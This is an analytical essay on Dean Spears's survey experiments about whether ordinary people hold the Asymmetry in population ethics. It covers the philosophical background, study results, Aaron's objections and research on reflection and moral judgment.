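# Dean Spears's survey experiments on the Asymmetry in population ethics

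## The Asymmetry and why its intuitive support matters

In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, the economist Dean Spears (2019) asked people in the United States whether the quality of a possible child's life is a moral reason for or against having the child. Most answered that a bad life counts against having the child and a good life counts in favour. Many philosophers would have predicted otherwise, because they believed ordinary moral thinking follows the Asymmetry, the principle that a possible child's bad life is a reason not to create the child, while a good life is no reason to create it.

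The Asymmetry belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Philosophers have argued about it since the 1960s, mostly by examining cases and their own reactions to them. Spears studied it with empirical social choice, a method from economics that uses questionnaires to find out which principles of fairness or welfare people endorse. He knew of no earlier use of that method on the Asymmetry.

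### The principle and its history

Suppose that any child a couple conceived this year would have a genetic condition that made its life very short and full of intense pain, with little else in it. Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, uses a case like this and observes that most people think it would be wrong to create the child, provided nothing important is at stake for anyone else. Now suppose instead that the child would have a worthwhile life, with a mixture of joy and sorrow. Most people see nothing wrong with the couple deciding not to have this child. Philosophers call the first child's life "not worth living", which on a common account means that the bad things in it outweigh the good, and the second child's life "worth living". They often write of "miserable" and "happy" people as shorthand.

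The idea goes back to the philosopher Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), which answers a stock objection to utilitarianism that if happiness is what matters, people must be obliged to have as many happy children as they can. Narveson replied that the classical utilitarians wanted everyone to be as happy as possible, which means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. This does not require creating more people. He also argued that, side effects aside, the birth of a happy child makes no one happier, because the people who already exist are no happier than before and the child cannot be happier than it was before it existed.

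On Narveson's account, the case of a miserable child differs from that of a happy one because of how people break duties. A couple who have no child cannot break a duty not to inflict suffering on a child of theirs, whereas a couple who knowingly have a miserable child do break it. Likewise, nobody can break a duty to make everyone as happy as possible toward a child who never exists. Narveson concluded that there can be a duty not to have a miserable child and no duty to have a happy one. He compared this to promising, where people must keep the promises they make but need not make as many as possible. He returned to the subject in *Moral problems of population* (1973), the source of a much-repeated slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

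Jeff McMahan (1981) later named the view "the Asymmetry" in *Problems of Population Theory*, a review of a collection that included another essay by Narveson, and wrote that common sense approved of it. He also argued that Narveson's premises could not support both parts of the view. Narveson held that being conceived does not affect a child for better or worse. That would explain why a happy child's prospects give nobody a reason to conceive it, but it would also mean that a miserable child's misery gives nobody a reason not to conceive it.

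### Four versions

Philosophers have since stated the Asymmetry in several ways, and evidence against one version may not count against another. All versions include the proviso "other things being equal", which excludes effects on parents, siblings and strangers.

| Version | If the life would be bad | If the life would be good |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Asymmetry | There is a moral reason not to create the person | There is no moral reason to create the person |
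| Weak Asymmetry | There is a moral reason not to create the person | There is a moral reason to create the person, but a weaker one |
| Permissibility version | Creating the person is wrong | Not creating the person is permissible |
| Value version | Adding the person makes the world worse | Adding the person does not make the world better |

McMahan's 1981 wording covered both the strict and the weak Asymmetry, since he wrote that a good life provides "no (or only a relatively weak)" reason for creating someone. Most later authors dropped the parenthesis, as did McMahan. Spears calls the strict version "absolute" and the weak one "quantitative".

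The value version concerns outcomes rather than reasons for action. In *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, Johann Frick (2014) first defends the strict Asymmetry about reasons, then argues that the value version is true because of it. Philosophers in the consequentialist tradition usually work in the other direction, settling which outcomes are better and deriving from that what people have reason to do.

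Spears tests the versions about reasons. He defines the Asymmetry as a joint claim about what counts as a reason for or against creating a child, and he notes that his survey questions do not ask about permissibility. Other considerations may outweigh a reason or leave a person free not to act on it. A couple with two children might agree that a third child's happiness would be a reason to have one, and still think themselves free to stop at two. They would then be rejecting the strict Asymmetry but keeping the permissibility version. So even if most people say that a good life counts in favour of creating a child, they may not believe in a duty to have children.

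Earl also distinguishes moral reasons that can ground an obligation from those that only make an act praiseworthy, which makes the strict version easier to accept than it may look. When he writes that a happy life gives "no moral reason" to create someone, he means no reason of the first kind, and he leaves open that having a happy child might be admirable. Spears's questions did not separate the two kinds, so a respondent could answer that a good life counts in favour of having the child without contradicting Earl.

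### Better and worse populations

The value version connects the Asymmetry to population axiologies, which are theories that rank outcomes as better or worse when they differ in who exists and how many. The simplest is the total view, on which the outcome with the greater sum of well-being is better. If ten people each have a well-being of 5, the sum is 50. Adding an eleventh person at 5 raises the sum to 55, so the outcome is better on the total view. Twenty people at 3 would make 60, which is better still, even though all of them are worse off than anyone in the original ten. McMahan listed this among the consequences that Narveson had wanted to avoid. Another was that a utilitarian who accepts the total view would have to accept that it is normally wrong to remain childless.

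The intuition of neutrality, which conflicts with the total view, is that adding a person with a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse. It covers only good lives, but anyone who accepts it and also thinks that adding a miserable person makes the world worse accepts the value version of the Asymmetry. To show the intuition's appeal, Frick relies mainly on John Broome, who had by then argued against it for almost fifteen years and admitted that he still felt drawn to it. Broome uses the example of road safety. Many of the people saved by a safer road go on to have children, who have children in turn, and the combined well-being of these descendants is generally far greater than that of the people saved. Yet nobody counts the descendants when working out the value of a safer road.

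Neutrality also bears on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important moral considerations in choosing what to do now. One argument for longtermism appeals to the enormous number of good lives that could exist if humanity survives. That argument is much weaker if the goodness of those lives is no reason to bring them about.

### Why so much rests on intuition

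The Asymmetry seems obvious to its defenders, but unlike many other moral principles that seem obvious, it does not follow from a more general one. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, calls it "intuitively compelling" and says it is extraordinarily difficult to justify, as he had found 27 years earlier.

McMahan explains the difficulty by noting that every life contains some bad things. If the bad things in a future life counted against creating the person and the good things counted for nothing, there would be an objection to having any child, even a very happy one. Hardly anyone believes that, so the good things must count somehow. McMahan proposes that defenders of the Asymmetry need to distinguish two functions that a good can have. It can cancel a bad of equal size, and it can give a reason of its own. Suppose a life would contain 80 units of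 good and 30 of bad. Thirty units of the good cancel the bad, so having the child is unobjectionable. The other 50 have to count for nothing, or there would be a reason to have the child. But goods have both functions when people decide how to treat someone who already exists. McMahan thought the distinction looked ad hoc, and he admitted that he did not know why goods should lose one of these functions in decisions about procreation.

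If that is the position, the main support for the Asymmetry is that it seems true. Melinda Roberts, who defends it, writes in a passage Spears quotes that further efforts on its behalf make no sense unless people find it highly intuitive. Frick says that he has no decisive argument against those who think good and bad lives count alike, and that in one sense he needs none, because so many people find the Asymmetry highly plausible. Earl suspects that philosophers who give it up do so because they don't find the intuition compelling or widespread enough to justify the theoretical machinery needed to save it. He finds both that motive and the intuition itself compelling.

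How widespread the intuition is, however, is a question of fact, and the philosophers who pronounced on it had not gone out to check. McMahan wrote in 2009 that "most of us" accept both parts of the Asymmetry. He has since narrowed the claim a little: McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, attributes the Asymmetry to most people, "or at least most secular people in the West". He cites no survey there either. (McMahan himself rejects the strict version. He thinks there is a reason to create happy people, weaker than the reason not to create equally miserable ones.)

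A survey can test whether the intuition behind the Asymmetry is widely shared, but it cannot settle whether the Asymmetry is true. Most people might be wrong about it, and a philosopher who finds it obvious after years of thought may trust that judgement over a stranger's. If the intuition is not widely shared, though, defenders have to rely on the intuitions of a smaller group and explain why those deserve more trust than everyone else's.

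### Doubts before the surveys

In *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (2016; in print 2017), Richard Yetter Chappell questioned the premise without running experiments. He grants that the strict Asymmetry looks plausible at first, but he thinks that people confuse it with more modest claims that are part of common sense, and that it loses its appeal once they see the difference.

Chappell thinks the confusion begins when people correctly observe that nobody has a duty to have happy children, then infer that there is nothing good about a happy child's coming to exist. The same inference fails in other cases. Most people deny that they must give away all they can to help the global poor, but they don't conclude that the welfare of the poor is worthless. They think such a duty would be too demanding. Chappell offers the same explanation for procreation. He suggests that pregnancy alone is arguably more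 demanding than giving up a kidney, and the parent must then either raise the child or part with it. Avoiding the birth of a miserable child, by contrast, is rarely a burden to anyone decent. The difference between the duties could therefore come entirely from how demanding they are.

To check this, Chappell removes the burdens of pregnancy and parenthood. He imagines that a colony of flourishing people will pop into existence in a distant, unreachable realm unless you pluck and eat a particular apple. He finds it clear that you have a good reason to leave the apple alone, and plausible that eating it would be wrong. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer describes a similar case for bad lives, in which pressing a button would, without burdening anybody, create a man named Zeke who would live through sixty years of suffering and no happiness. Pressing it is clearly wrong.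 If both verdicts are right, then there are reasons to create good lives as well as reasons not to create bad ones, even when pregnancy and parenthood aren't involved. The reasons may still differ in strength, and Chappell is willing to accept the weak Asymmetry.

A defender of the strict version need not be persuaded by Chappell's argument, because it starts from the premise that it is good in itself for very good lives to come into existence, which is almost exactly what the value version denies. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"* identifies this premise as the core of his refutation. Chappell's evidence about what most people think is his own reaction to the apple and his hope that most of his readers will share it. McMahan's evidence for the opposite conclusion was no better. By 2017, then, competent philosophers disagreed about what the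 common-sense view is, which is a fairly good reason to ask people outside philosophy.

The disagreement continued after Spears's study. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, still write that many find the Asymmetry plausible. In a footnote they record Chappell's dissent, Spears's finding, and the philosopher Jonas Aaron's objection that the surveys did not properly test the intuition. Their paper examines a family of theories designed to accommodate the permissibility version of the Asymmetry. In these theories, whether an act is permissible depends on whether the agent actually performs it. In the simplest of them, a person who declines to create a miserable child would also have acted permissibly by creating it, because the child's suffering matters only if the child comes to exist. Campbell and Kaczmarek point out that if the Asymmetry lacks the support its proponents claim,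 such theories may rely on problematic assumptions to accommodate a principle that is not deeply intuitive.

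## The survey experiments and the dispute over what they measured

Spears recruited his respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do short paid tasks. He admitted only workers in the United States and let nobody take part twice. These workers are more varied than the university students who take part in most studies in empirical social choice, but they are not a representative sample of Americans.

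Researchers who use this method ask people to judge a concrete story instead of asking directly about the principle being tested. They also don't pay people more for particular answers, although experimental economists usually do. Schokkaert and Tarroux explain both practices in *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (2021). A direct question about a principle forces people to think abstractly about an unfamiliar problem, so the wording can easily influence their answers. Payment would bring in self-interest, when the aim is to learn what people think is right.

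### The couple and the third child

The story is about a couple with two children and a happy family. The mother is not pregnant. The couple see reasons for and against conceiving a third child and have not yet decided what the right thing to do is.

In Study 1a, which Spears ran in autumn 2014, respondents read seven possible facts in random order and said whether each counted morally in favour of having the child, counted morally against it, or was ethically irrelevant. The instructions asked them to imagine that the couple somehow knew each fact. Only two facts mattered for the results: that the child would have an especially good and happy life, well worth living and full of joy, and that the child would have an especially bad and unhappy life, not worth living and full of pain. The other five were included to help respondents get used to an unusual task. They were that the couple would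 soon inherit a fortune, that the father would probably die within 10 to 20 years, that both parents were doctors who would have to leave life-saving work for a time, that the child would be good at sports, and that the relatives were hoping for another baby.

Study 1b gave the same story to different people but asked only about the good life and the bad life. Respondents answered on a nine-point scale, from "counts very strongly against" through "irrelevant" to "counts very strongly in favour". To compare the two studies, Spears treated any answer other than the midpoint as a judgement that the fact was relevant.

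| Which life counts morally? | Study 1a (n = 232) | Study 1b (n = 186) |
|---|---|---|
| Both (both-count answer) | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the bad life (strict Asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Only the good life | 4.7% | 3.2% |

About three in four people in each study answered that both lives count. Spears adds that the strict Asymmetry was too rare for its frequency to be statistically distinguishable from that of the view that neither life matters. The main result does not depend on this claim, which holds for Study 1a, where the percentages correspond to 29 people and 20, but looks wrong for Study 1b, where they correspond to 28 and 13. If the two answers were equally common, chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in a hundred.

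The table leaves out the 10.1% of people who completed the survey but gave a perverse answer, such as that a good life counts against having the child. Spears took them to be inattentive. Some inattentive people must remain in the table, because random clicking sometimes produces a sensible combination of answers. The two questions had three possible answers each, which makes nine combinations, and five of them are perverse. If random clicking produced all the perverse answers in Study 1a, it would also have put about 2% of respondents in each row of the table, which is a large part of the smallest row but very little of the largest.

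In Study 1a, men were more likely than women to give the both-count answer (84% against 67%) and less likely to give the strict Asymmetry answer (7% against 17%). Most of the difference came from answers about the good life, which 87% of men and 72% of women thought relevant. Spears had not designed the study to explain this difference, but he suggests that men may underestimate the costs of bearing and raising children, which fall mostly on women, and that the politics of abortion may have influenced some answers. If either suggestion is right, some respondents considered things that the question had asked them to leave aside.

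The nine-point scale in Study 1b also let Spears look for the weak Asymmetry. For each person, he subtracted the strength of the good-life rating from the strength of the bad-life rating, so someone who rated the bad life −4 and the good life +2 would score 2. He tentatively interprets the scores as evidence that some people accept the weak Asymmetry. But an average above zero is poor evidence for that, because the 15% who gave the good life no weight would raise the average by themselves.

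### One life per respondent

In early 2015, Spears ran Study 2, in which each respondent considered only one possible life. He described that life as a step on a ladder that economists often use to measure life satisfaction, where step 0 is the worst possible life and step 10 the best. Respondents first practised by placing themselves on the ladder, then the average American, a very poor person in a developing country, and a financially secure American with a fulfilling career and a healthy family. They then read the story of the couple and learned that the third child would certainly have a life at a particular step, which a computer had picked at random. At the end, Spears asked the 426 respondents to recall the step and to say whether the woman in the story was pregnant, and only 239 got both right.

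The share of people who counted the child's life in favour of having the child rose by 5.4 percentage points with each step up the ladder, or by 6.0 points among the 239 who passed the checks. If everyone held the strict Asymmetry, that share would be zero at every step. People also counted lives at steps 8 to 10 in favour more often than lives at steps 6 and 7. This rules out one explanation of Study 1's results, that people took a "good" life to mean merely one that was not bad.

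The share who counted the life against having the child fell faster, by 8.6 points a step, or 9.5 among those who passed the checks. The difference is too large to put down to chance, and one would expect it if people held the weak Asymmetry. Spears is still cautious, because nobody knows how respondents spaced the steps in their minds. The move from 0 to 1 may make more difference to a life than the move from 9 to 10. The slopes also reflect how many people count a life, whereas the weak Asymmetry is about how heavily they count it. If a quarter of people held the strict Asymmetry and everyone else weighed good and bad lives equally, the "in favour" line would still be flatter.

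A more striking result of Study 2 is how few participants counted even the best possible life in favour. Spears did not discuss this, but Aaron (2022) did in *Reply to Spears’s ‘The Asymmetry of Population Ethics’*, where he used the published graphs to estimate the share at about 47% of the 239 participants.

A regression table in the appendix to Spears's paper allows a further calculation, which he does not do himself. On the straight lines he fitted to all 426 answers, 75% of people count the worst life against having the child, and 53% count the best life in favour (−0.016 + 10 × 0.0543 = 0.527). No respondent judged both lives, but the lives were assigned at random, so the groups should be alike. If 100 such people judged both, 75 would count the worst life against. Even if all 53 who count the best life in favour were among those 75, the other 22 would count the worst life against without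 counting the best life in favour. At least 22% of people must therefore fit the pattern of the strict Asymmetry, and at most 53% can hold the view that both lives count, which three-quarters reported in Study 1.

The actual share who fit the Asymmetry could be well above this minimum. The same subtraction gives 8% for Study 1a, where the true figure was 12.5%, and 12% for Study 1b, where it was 15.1%. But the 22% is rough. Fewer than 40 people saw each step of the ladder, so sampling error could move it by about ten points in either direction. Straight lines also fit poorly at the ends, and the one for "against" drops below zero before step 10. Careless answering does not seem to explain the gap, since it widens to about 27 points among the 239 people who passed the checks.

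The studies may differ because everyone in Study 1 judged both lives. After counting a miserable life as a reason against having the child, a person may feel inconsistent calling a happy life irrelevant, or may realize from the comparison that the happy life matters too. The order of the questions affected some people's answers in Study 1, which suggests that the comparison influences judgments. But Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, found no effect of seeing both cases when they asked whether adding a happy or an unhappy person would make the world better or worse. People judged the two equally strongly whether they saw one case or both.

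The wording of the answers had also changed. In Study 2, the option "ethically irrelevant" came with a remark that the fact might still matter to the couple "for reasons unrelated to morality". That option would suit someone who thinks a happy child would be lovely for the couple, but not a moral matter. In Study 1, the same person might have settled for "in favour". The new wording could also have drawn people away from counting the bad life, and the share who counted it did fall, from 87% in Study 1a to 75%. The share who counted the good life fell about twice as much, from 79% to 53%.

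If the wording made the difference, many people in Study 1 were reporting a reason they did not regard as moral, and the figure of three-quarters is too high. If the comparison made the difference, it is less clear which study better reflects what people think, since a comparison can clarify a judgement as well as distort it. Spears changed both at once and also replaced a vivid description of joy or pain with a number, so his results cannot show which change made the difference.

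### Aaron's objections

Aaron's main argument is that respondents could have ticked "in favour" for a good life without believing that a child's happiness is, by itself, a reason to create the child. He concludes that the study is invalid.

Respondents may have been thinking of the family. A happy child would probably bring joy to its parents and siblings, and the questions in Studies 1 and 2 did not tell people to ignore that. Unstated assumptions of this kind have misled researchers before. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe German surveys in which people from the East seemed to favor redistribution more than people from the West. Both groups turned out to want the same degree of inequality, but the Easterners believed that existing inequality was greater.

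Spears had foreseen the problem. In January 2018 he ran Study 3, which repeated Study 2 with 264 new people. Half read an extra passage telling them to assume that the parents, their other children and everyone else except the new baby would be equally well off either way. If benefits to the family had explained the earlier answers, this passage should have weakened the link between the child's quality of life and the judgement that it counts in favour of having the child, but Spears found no effect.

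The study was too small to support that conclusion firmly. Without the passage, each step up the ladder raised the share of "in favour" answers by 5.4 percentage points. The passage changed this by an estimated 0.4 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.7 to +3.4 points a step. The passage could therefore have halved the effect of each step or increased it by more than half. Spears writes that the absence of an effect is not merely due to noisy results, because the estimate itself is close to zero, but an estimate this imprecise can be close to zero by chance. In his favour, the estimates lean against Aaron. On the fitted lines, people who had read the passage counted the best possible life in favour about 7 points more often than those who had not.

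Aaron also objects that the passage says nobody else's welfare will change, but not that the parents know this. He compares them to a doctor who is convinced that a medicine will cure her patient. Many people would say that she has a reason to give it, even if it will in fact do nothing. Similarly, parents who expect a child to bring joy to the family may seem to have a reason to conceive it, even if they are mistaken. This is possible but demanding, since respondents would have to read that the family will be no better off and then suppose that the parents believe otherwise.

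A different worry is that good news about the child might only remove a reason against having it. The couple in the story are undecided, perhaps because they fear that a third child would be seriously ill and leave them little time for the other two. Learning that the child will be very happy would relieve that fear. The news is clearly relevant to their decision, and respondents can say so only by answering "in favour". Study 2 gives some reason to doubt that this explains most of the answers. A life at step 6 or 7 should already remove any fear of a miserable child, yet respondents said even more often that lives at steps 8 to 10 counted in favour.

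Aaron's subtlest objection concerns what he calls dampeners, which weaken the reasons against an act without being reasons for it. As McMahan pointed out, defenders of the Asymmetry already need the joys of a happy life to work this way, cancelling its pains without giving anyone a reason to create it. Aaron extends the idea to the rest of the family. Suppose the parents believe they ought to look after their children themselves, even though the children would do just as well in childcare. A third child would leave them less time to do this. The new child's joy might make this neglect easier to justify without being a reason to have the child. A respondent who thought so would again have no suitable answer except "in favour". The passage in Study 3 would not help, because the parents are worried about neglecting a duty, which they could do without changing anyone's welfare.

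Lastly, some respondents may have had religious motives, which philosophers usually set aside when they discuss the Asymmetry. Spears did not report his respondents' beliefs, so this is hard to assess. A belief that God commands people to have children would not explain why better lives more often counted in favour of having the child, because the command applies whatever the child's life would be like. A belief that a flourishing life honours God might explain this pattern.

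All of these objections suggest that Spears counted too many people as rejecting the Asymmetry, but none comes with evidence of how many. In Study 1a, 172 people gave the both-count answer and 29 gave the answer that fits the strict Asymmetry. For the Asymmetry to be the majority view in that sample, just over half of the 172 would have to have meant something other than what they ticked. Any one of Aaron's sources alone seems unlikely to produce that many misreadings. Study 2 makes them more plausible, because using a different set of answers and a single life reduced the share who counted a good life in favour to about half.

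### Is it still an intuition?

In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) accepts that no questionnaire is perfect and that the true share of people who find the Asymmetry plausible is almost certainly not a number in his paper. But he argues that philosophers value the Asymmetry because it is supposed to be an intuition people have before they have a theory. If isolating it takes as much philosophical sophistication as Aaron's argument implies, Spears asks whether it is a pre-theoretical intuition at all or "just another scholarly proposition".

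This works well against the objection about dampeners. Ordinary people may have no view on whether a child's joy favours having the child or merely weakens the case against. If so, their intuition is only that a good life helps to make creating someone all right, and the more specific claim that a good life is no reason to create someone comes from philosophers. Similarly, few people draw Earl's distinction between two kinds of moral reason before they read philosophy.

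The reply is much weaker against the objection about the family. A respondent needs only a story with no parents or siblings to set aside their happiness. Chappell's case of the apple and the distant colony is such a story, and people can react to it without any theory. Designing the question takes sophistication, but the respondent's judgement is still intuitive. Similarly, speakers of a language can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule, though a linguist may need carefully chosen sentences to find out what the rule is.

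However, Schokkaert and Tarroux warn that the more researchers make people think about a question, the more the questionnaire's design can shape their answers, especially if they had no strong opinion to begin with. Aaron sees a related problem with simply adding more answers to the list, because people might feel that there is more reason overall to have the child without knowing where that feeling comes from. He would rather use further thought experiments that separate the child's happiness from everything else, and Spears says he would be excited to read experiments that test Aaron's hypotheses.

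Spears also argues that the exact number matters little, because support for the Asymmetry is partial whether a quarter, a half or three-quarters of people find it intuitive. Aaron agrees that some people have the intuition and some do not. Spears is claiming less here than in the 2019 paper, which reported that few respondents supported the Asymmetry. If three-quarters of people did find it intuitive, McMahan would have been right to say that "most of us" accept it.

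## Whether reflection changes people's answers

People might disagree about the Asymmetry partly because some have thought about it harder than others. Spears suggests that some people are drawn to it by a gut reaction and give it up when they reflect. If he is right, its defenders have to worry about where the intuition comes from as well as how many people share it.

### Two kinds of thinking

Spears takes this idea from the psychologist Joshua Greene. According to Greene's dual-process theory, moral judgments come from two kinds of thinking, one fast and automatic, the other slow, effortful and conscious. He argues that automatic thinking tends to produce judgments that people would defend by appeal to rights and duties, while deliberate thinking tends to produce judgments that weigh costs against benefits.

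Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, illustrates the theory with two well-known cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting it. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people disapprove, although the numbers are the same. According to Greene, the thought of pushing the man triggers a strong automatic response that deliberate thinking rarely overrides.

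Similarly, Spears expected people to automatically count a child's misery against having the child and treat its happiness as irrelevant. He expected some of them to change their minds about happiness if they thought further.

To study this, Spears used the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three arithmetic puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think of ten cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Someone who gets it right has presumably checked the first answer that came to mind.

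Researchers use the puzzles both to measure how reflective people are and to make them temporarily more reflective. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, tried the second use by having some participants do the puzzles before judging three dilemmas and the others do them afterwards. In one dilemma, a submarine captain can save his crew from running out of oxygen only by shooting a dying crewman. People who did the puzzles first rated such killings as more acceptable, at 3.77 on a seven-point scale against 3.25 for the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty (p = 0.05).

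### Spears's three tests

In Study 1, Spears randomized whether people judged the good life or the bad one first. He reasoned that people who had already considered the bad life would reflect more because they would compare the good life with it, while people who saw the good life first would be more likely to follow their gut reaction.

In Study 1a, asking about the good life first lowered the share of answers that both the good life and the bad life count by 11.9 percentage points. The group sizes and the last two rows of this table are calculated from the figures in Spears's appendix.

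| Which life counts morally? | Bad life first (n = 127) | Good life first (n = 105) |
|---|---|---|
| Both (both-count answer) | 79.5% | 67.6% |
| Only the bad life (strict Asymmetry) | 10.2% | 15.2% |
| Only the good life | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| Neither | 8.7% | 8.6% |

The Asymmetry gained 5 points, less than half of the drop, and chance could easily explain the increase. The reverse of the Asymmetry, that only the good life counts, gained the most, but the numbers are tiny (2 people against 9). Many of these answers were probably careless, since hardly anyone can seriously believe that a happy life matters and a life full of pain doesn't.

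Spears also looked at how the order effect varied with people's scores on the three puzzles at the end of the survey. In his regression, the effect was 27.3 points for someone who got every puzzle wrong. Each correct answer reduced it by 8.53 points, leaving 1.7 points for someone who got all three right. Study 1b gave a similar result. On its nine-point scale, people rated the bad life more strongly than the good one. This gap was wider when the good life came first, mainly among low scorers (p = 0.075 for the difference between low and high scorers).

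Study 2 was a better test because Spears tried to change how people were thinking instead of sorting them by how they usually think. Half the respondents did the puzzles before the question about the child, and half did them after. Each person judged only one life, so the order of good and bad lives could not affect the answers. Among people who did the puzzles first, the share who counted the child's life in favour of having the child rose more steeply as the life got better than it did among the others (p = 0.077). Doing the puzzles first made no such difference to how often people counted a life against having the child. Greene's theory would predict this if ignoring a child's happiness is an automatic reaction.

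The evidence from all three studies is borderline. In Study 1a, chance would produce a fall in the order effect as steep as the one Spears found about one time in twelve. The result is stronger for whether people counted the good life, where chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. Spears notes that his p-value for Study 2 is conservative because the theory predicts the direction of the effect. But he does not test whether the puzzles affected answers about good lives more than answers about bad ones, and finding a near-significant effect on one but not the other does not establish a difference between them.

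### Do more reflective people reject the Asymmetry?

In a footnote to his 2022 reply to Aaron, Spears writes that people who solved the puzzles correctly were more likely to reject the Asymmetry. His regressions for Study 1a do not support this. With each additional correct answer, the share of people giving the both-count answer was 6.9 points lower among those who saw the bad life first and 1.6 points higher among those who saw the good life first. Overall, people with higher scores gave the both-count answer slightly less often and the Asymmetry answer slightly more often, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The footnote may be true of Study 1b, for which the appendix has no matching table.

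The same regression raises a problem for the idea that question order works by making people reflect. Low scorers on the three puzzles who saw the bad life first gave the both-count answer most often. Compared with that group, the rate was 27 points lower among low scorers who saw the good life first, 21 points lower among people who got all three puzzles right and saw the bad life first, and 22 points lower among those who got all three right and saw the good life first. If seeing the bad life first makes people reflect, and reflection leads them to count a good life, the high scorers should have answered like the low scorers who saw the bad life first. Instead they answered much like the low scorers who saw the good life first.

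A wish to look consistent would explain the order effect at least as well as reflection would. Someone who has just said that a miserable life counts against having a child may feel obliged to say that a happy life counts in favour, without thinking any harder. Spears has no separate sign of reflection, such as longer response times, to distinguish the two explanations. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, make a related complaint about dual-process research on moral judgment. They argue that researchers often infer how a person reasoned from the answer the person gave, and that a study that assumes this link cannot test it.

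Reflection does not reliably remove order effects in other studies either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order of trolley problems affected professional philosophers' judgments as much as other academics'. Making participants wait and consider different versions of the case did not reduce the effect. Order effects do not always appear, though. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to rate the addition of a happy person and of an unhappy person to the world, and the order made no significant difference.

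### Do the puzzles make people reflect?

Study 2 avoids the problem of question order, but it relies on three short puzzles making people more reflective. Attempts to replicate Paxton and his colleagues' experiment have mostly failed. Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, reviews them and adds his own. A 2017 replication with about 300 people found no significant difference between those who did the puzzles first and those who did them last. In a smaller one from 2019, people who did the puzzles first rated the killings as slightly *less* acceptable. The same happened in Pereira's own study of 160 people, which used mostly new puzzles because many survey-takers already know the old ones. The one success he lists is a 2014 study by Paxton and colleagues themselves, with a different dilemma and 17 participants.

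*Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples* (Byrd 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with ten thought experiments from epistemology, ethics and the philosophy of mind. Taking a reflection test beforehand did not change people's answers. Rehren combined 68 studies (14,003 participants) that used puzzles, instructions, time limits, memory tasks or fatigue to encourage or hamper deliberate thinking. On average, the effect on judgments about sacrificing one person to save others was in the direction Greene predicts, but it was not statistically significant. None of this research was about having children, so it does not refute Study 2. But it makes that study's p-value of 0.077 less persuasive, because attempts to change answers this way have seldom worked elsewhere.

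The link between people's usual style of thinking and their moral judgments has held up better. In *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, Gouiran and Cova (2024) report that more reflective people are more likely to say it is permissible to sacrifice one person for several, but no more likely to say that one should. They found evidence that reflective people are more lenient in general, including about minor wrongs that involve no dilemma. Leniency would not lead people to count a child's happiness as a moral reason. It might make them readier to call a fact "ethically irrelevant", which would fit the lower share of "both count" answers among high scorers who saw the bad life first.

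It is also unclear what the puzzles measure. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment*, found that similar puzzles without a tempting wrong answer could predict utilitarian judgments just as well, so a high score may have little to do with a habit of overriding gut reactions.

### Asking people to think harder

Caviola and colleagues tested the effect of reflection more directly in two experiments on whether people prefer populations with more total happiness or more happiness per person. They told some participants to answer quickly and follow their gut, and the others to think long and hard and not blindly follow their first reaction.

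In Study 3c, 213 people compared a civilization of 1,000 people at the top of a happiness scale (+100) with larger, less happy ones, ranging from 100,000 people at +90 to a billion at +50. Another 248 people compared populations that were unhappy to the same degrees. Both groups answered on a scale from 1 (definitely prefer the better average) to 7 (definitely prefer the better total). Reflection raised the mean answer from about 3.4 to 3.9 for happy populations and from about 3.7 to 4.0 for unhappy ones (p = 0.007 for the two together). People who reflected still preferred the 1,000 very happy people to the billion at +50.

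Study 3d is closer to the Asymmetry because it involved adding people. Participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with a population that had the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 who were less happy but still had lives worth living. On the total view, the larger population is better. An answer of 4 meant that the two populations were equally good. People who followed their gut leaned towards the smaller population, with a mean of 3.3, while people who reflected were almost evenly balanced, with a mean of 3.9. Reflection therefore weakened the preference for higher average happiness, but it did not clearly weaken the intuition of neutrality, since someone who holds that intuition would answer 4.

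Other participants in Study 3d judged populations of miserable people. Even those who reflected tended to prefer adding 1,000 miserable people (a mean of 3.0) if the newcomers were slightly less miserable than the others and so improved the average. Both the total view and the value version of the Asymmetry imply that adding them makes things worse. Reflection may have made people's answers a little more defensible, but the answers still did not match either theory.

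Caviola and colleagues do not conclude that reflection always favours totals. In Study 3c, participants could read the average directly but had to multiply to get the total. If the total were easier to see, gut reactions might favour it instead. The instructions may also have influenced the answers directly, because telling people not to trust their first reaction suggests something is wrong with it.

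### From psychology to ethics

Even if reflection did weaken the Asymmetry, people who think hard can still reach the wrong answer. Spears therefore adds a rule that Greene proposed in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). Greene compares automatic judgments to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the conditions they were designed for. He thinks people can rely on automatic moral judgments about problems that evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared them for. When a problem is unfamiliar in all these ways, he argues, it would take a miracle for those judgments to be reliable, so people should rely more on deliberate reasoning.

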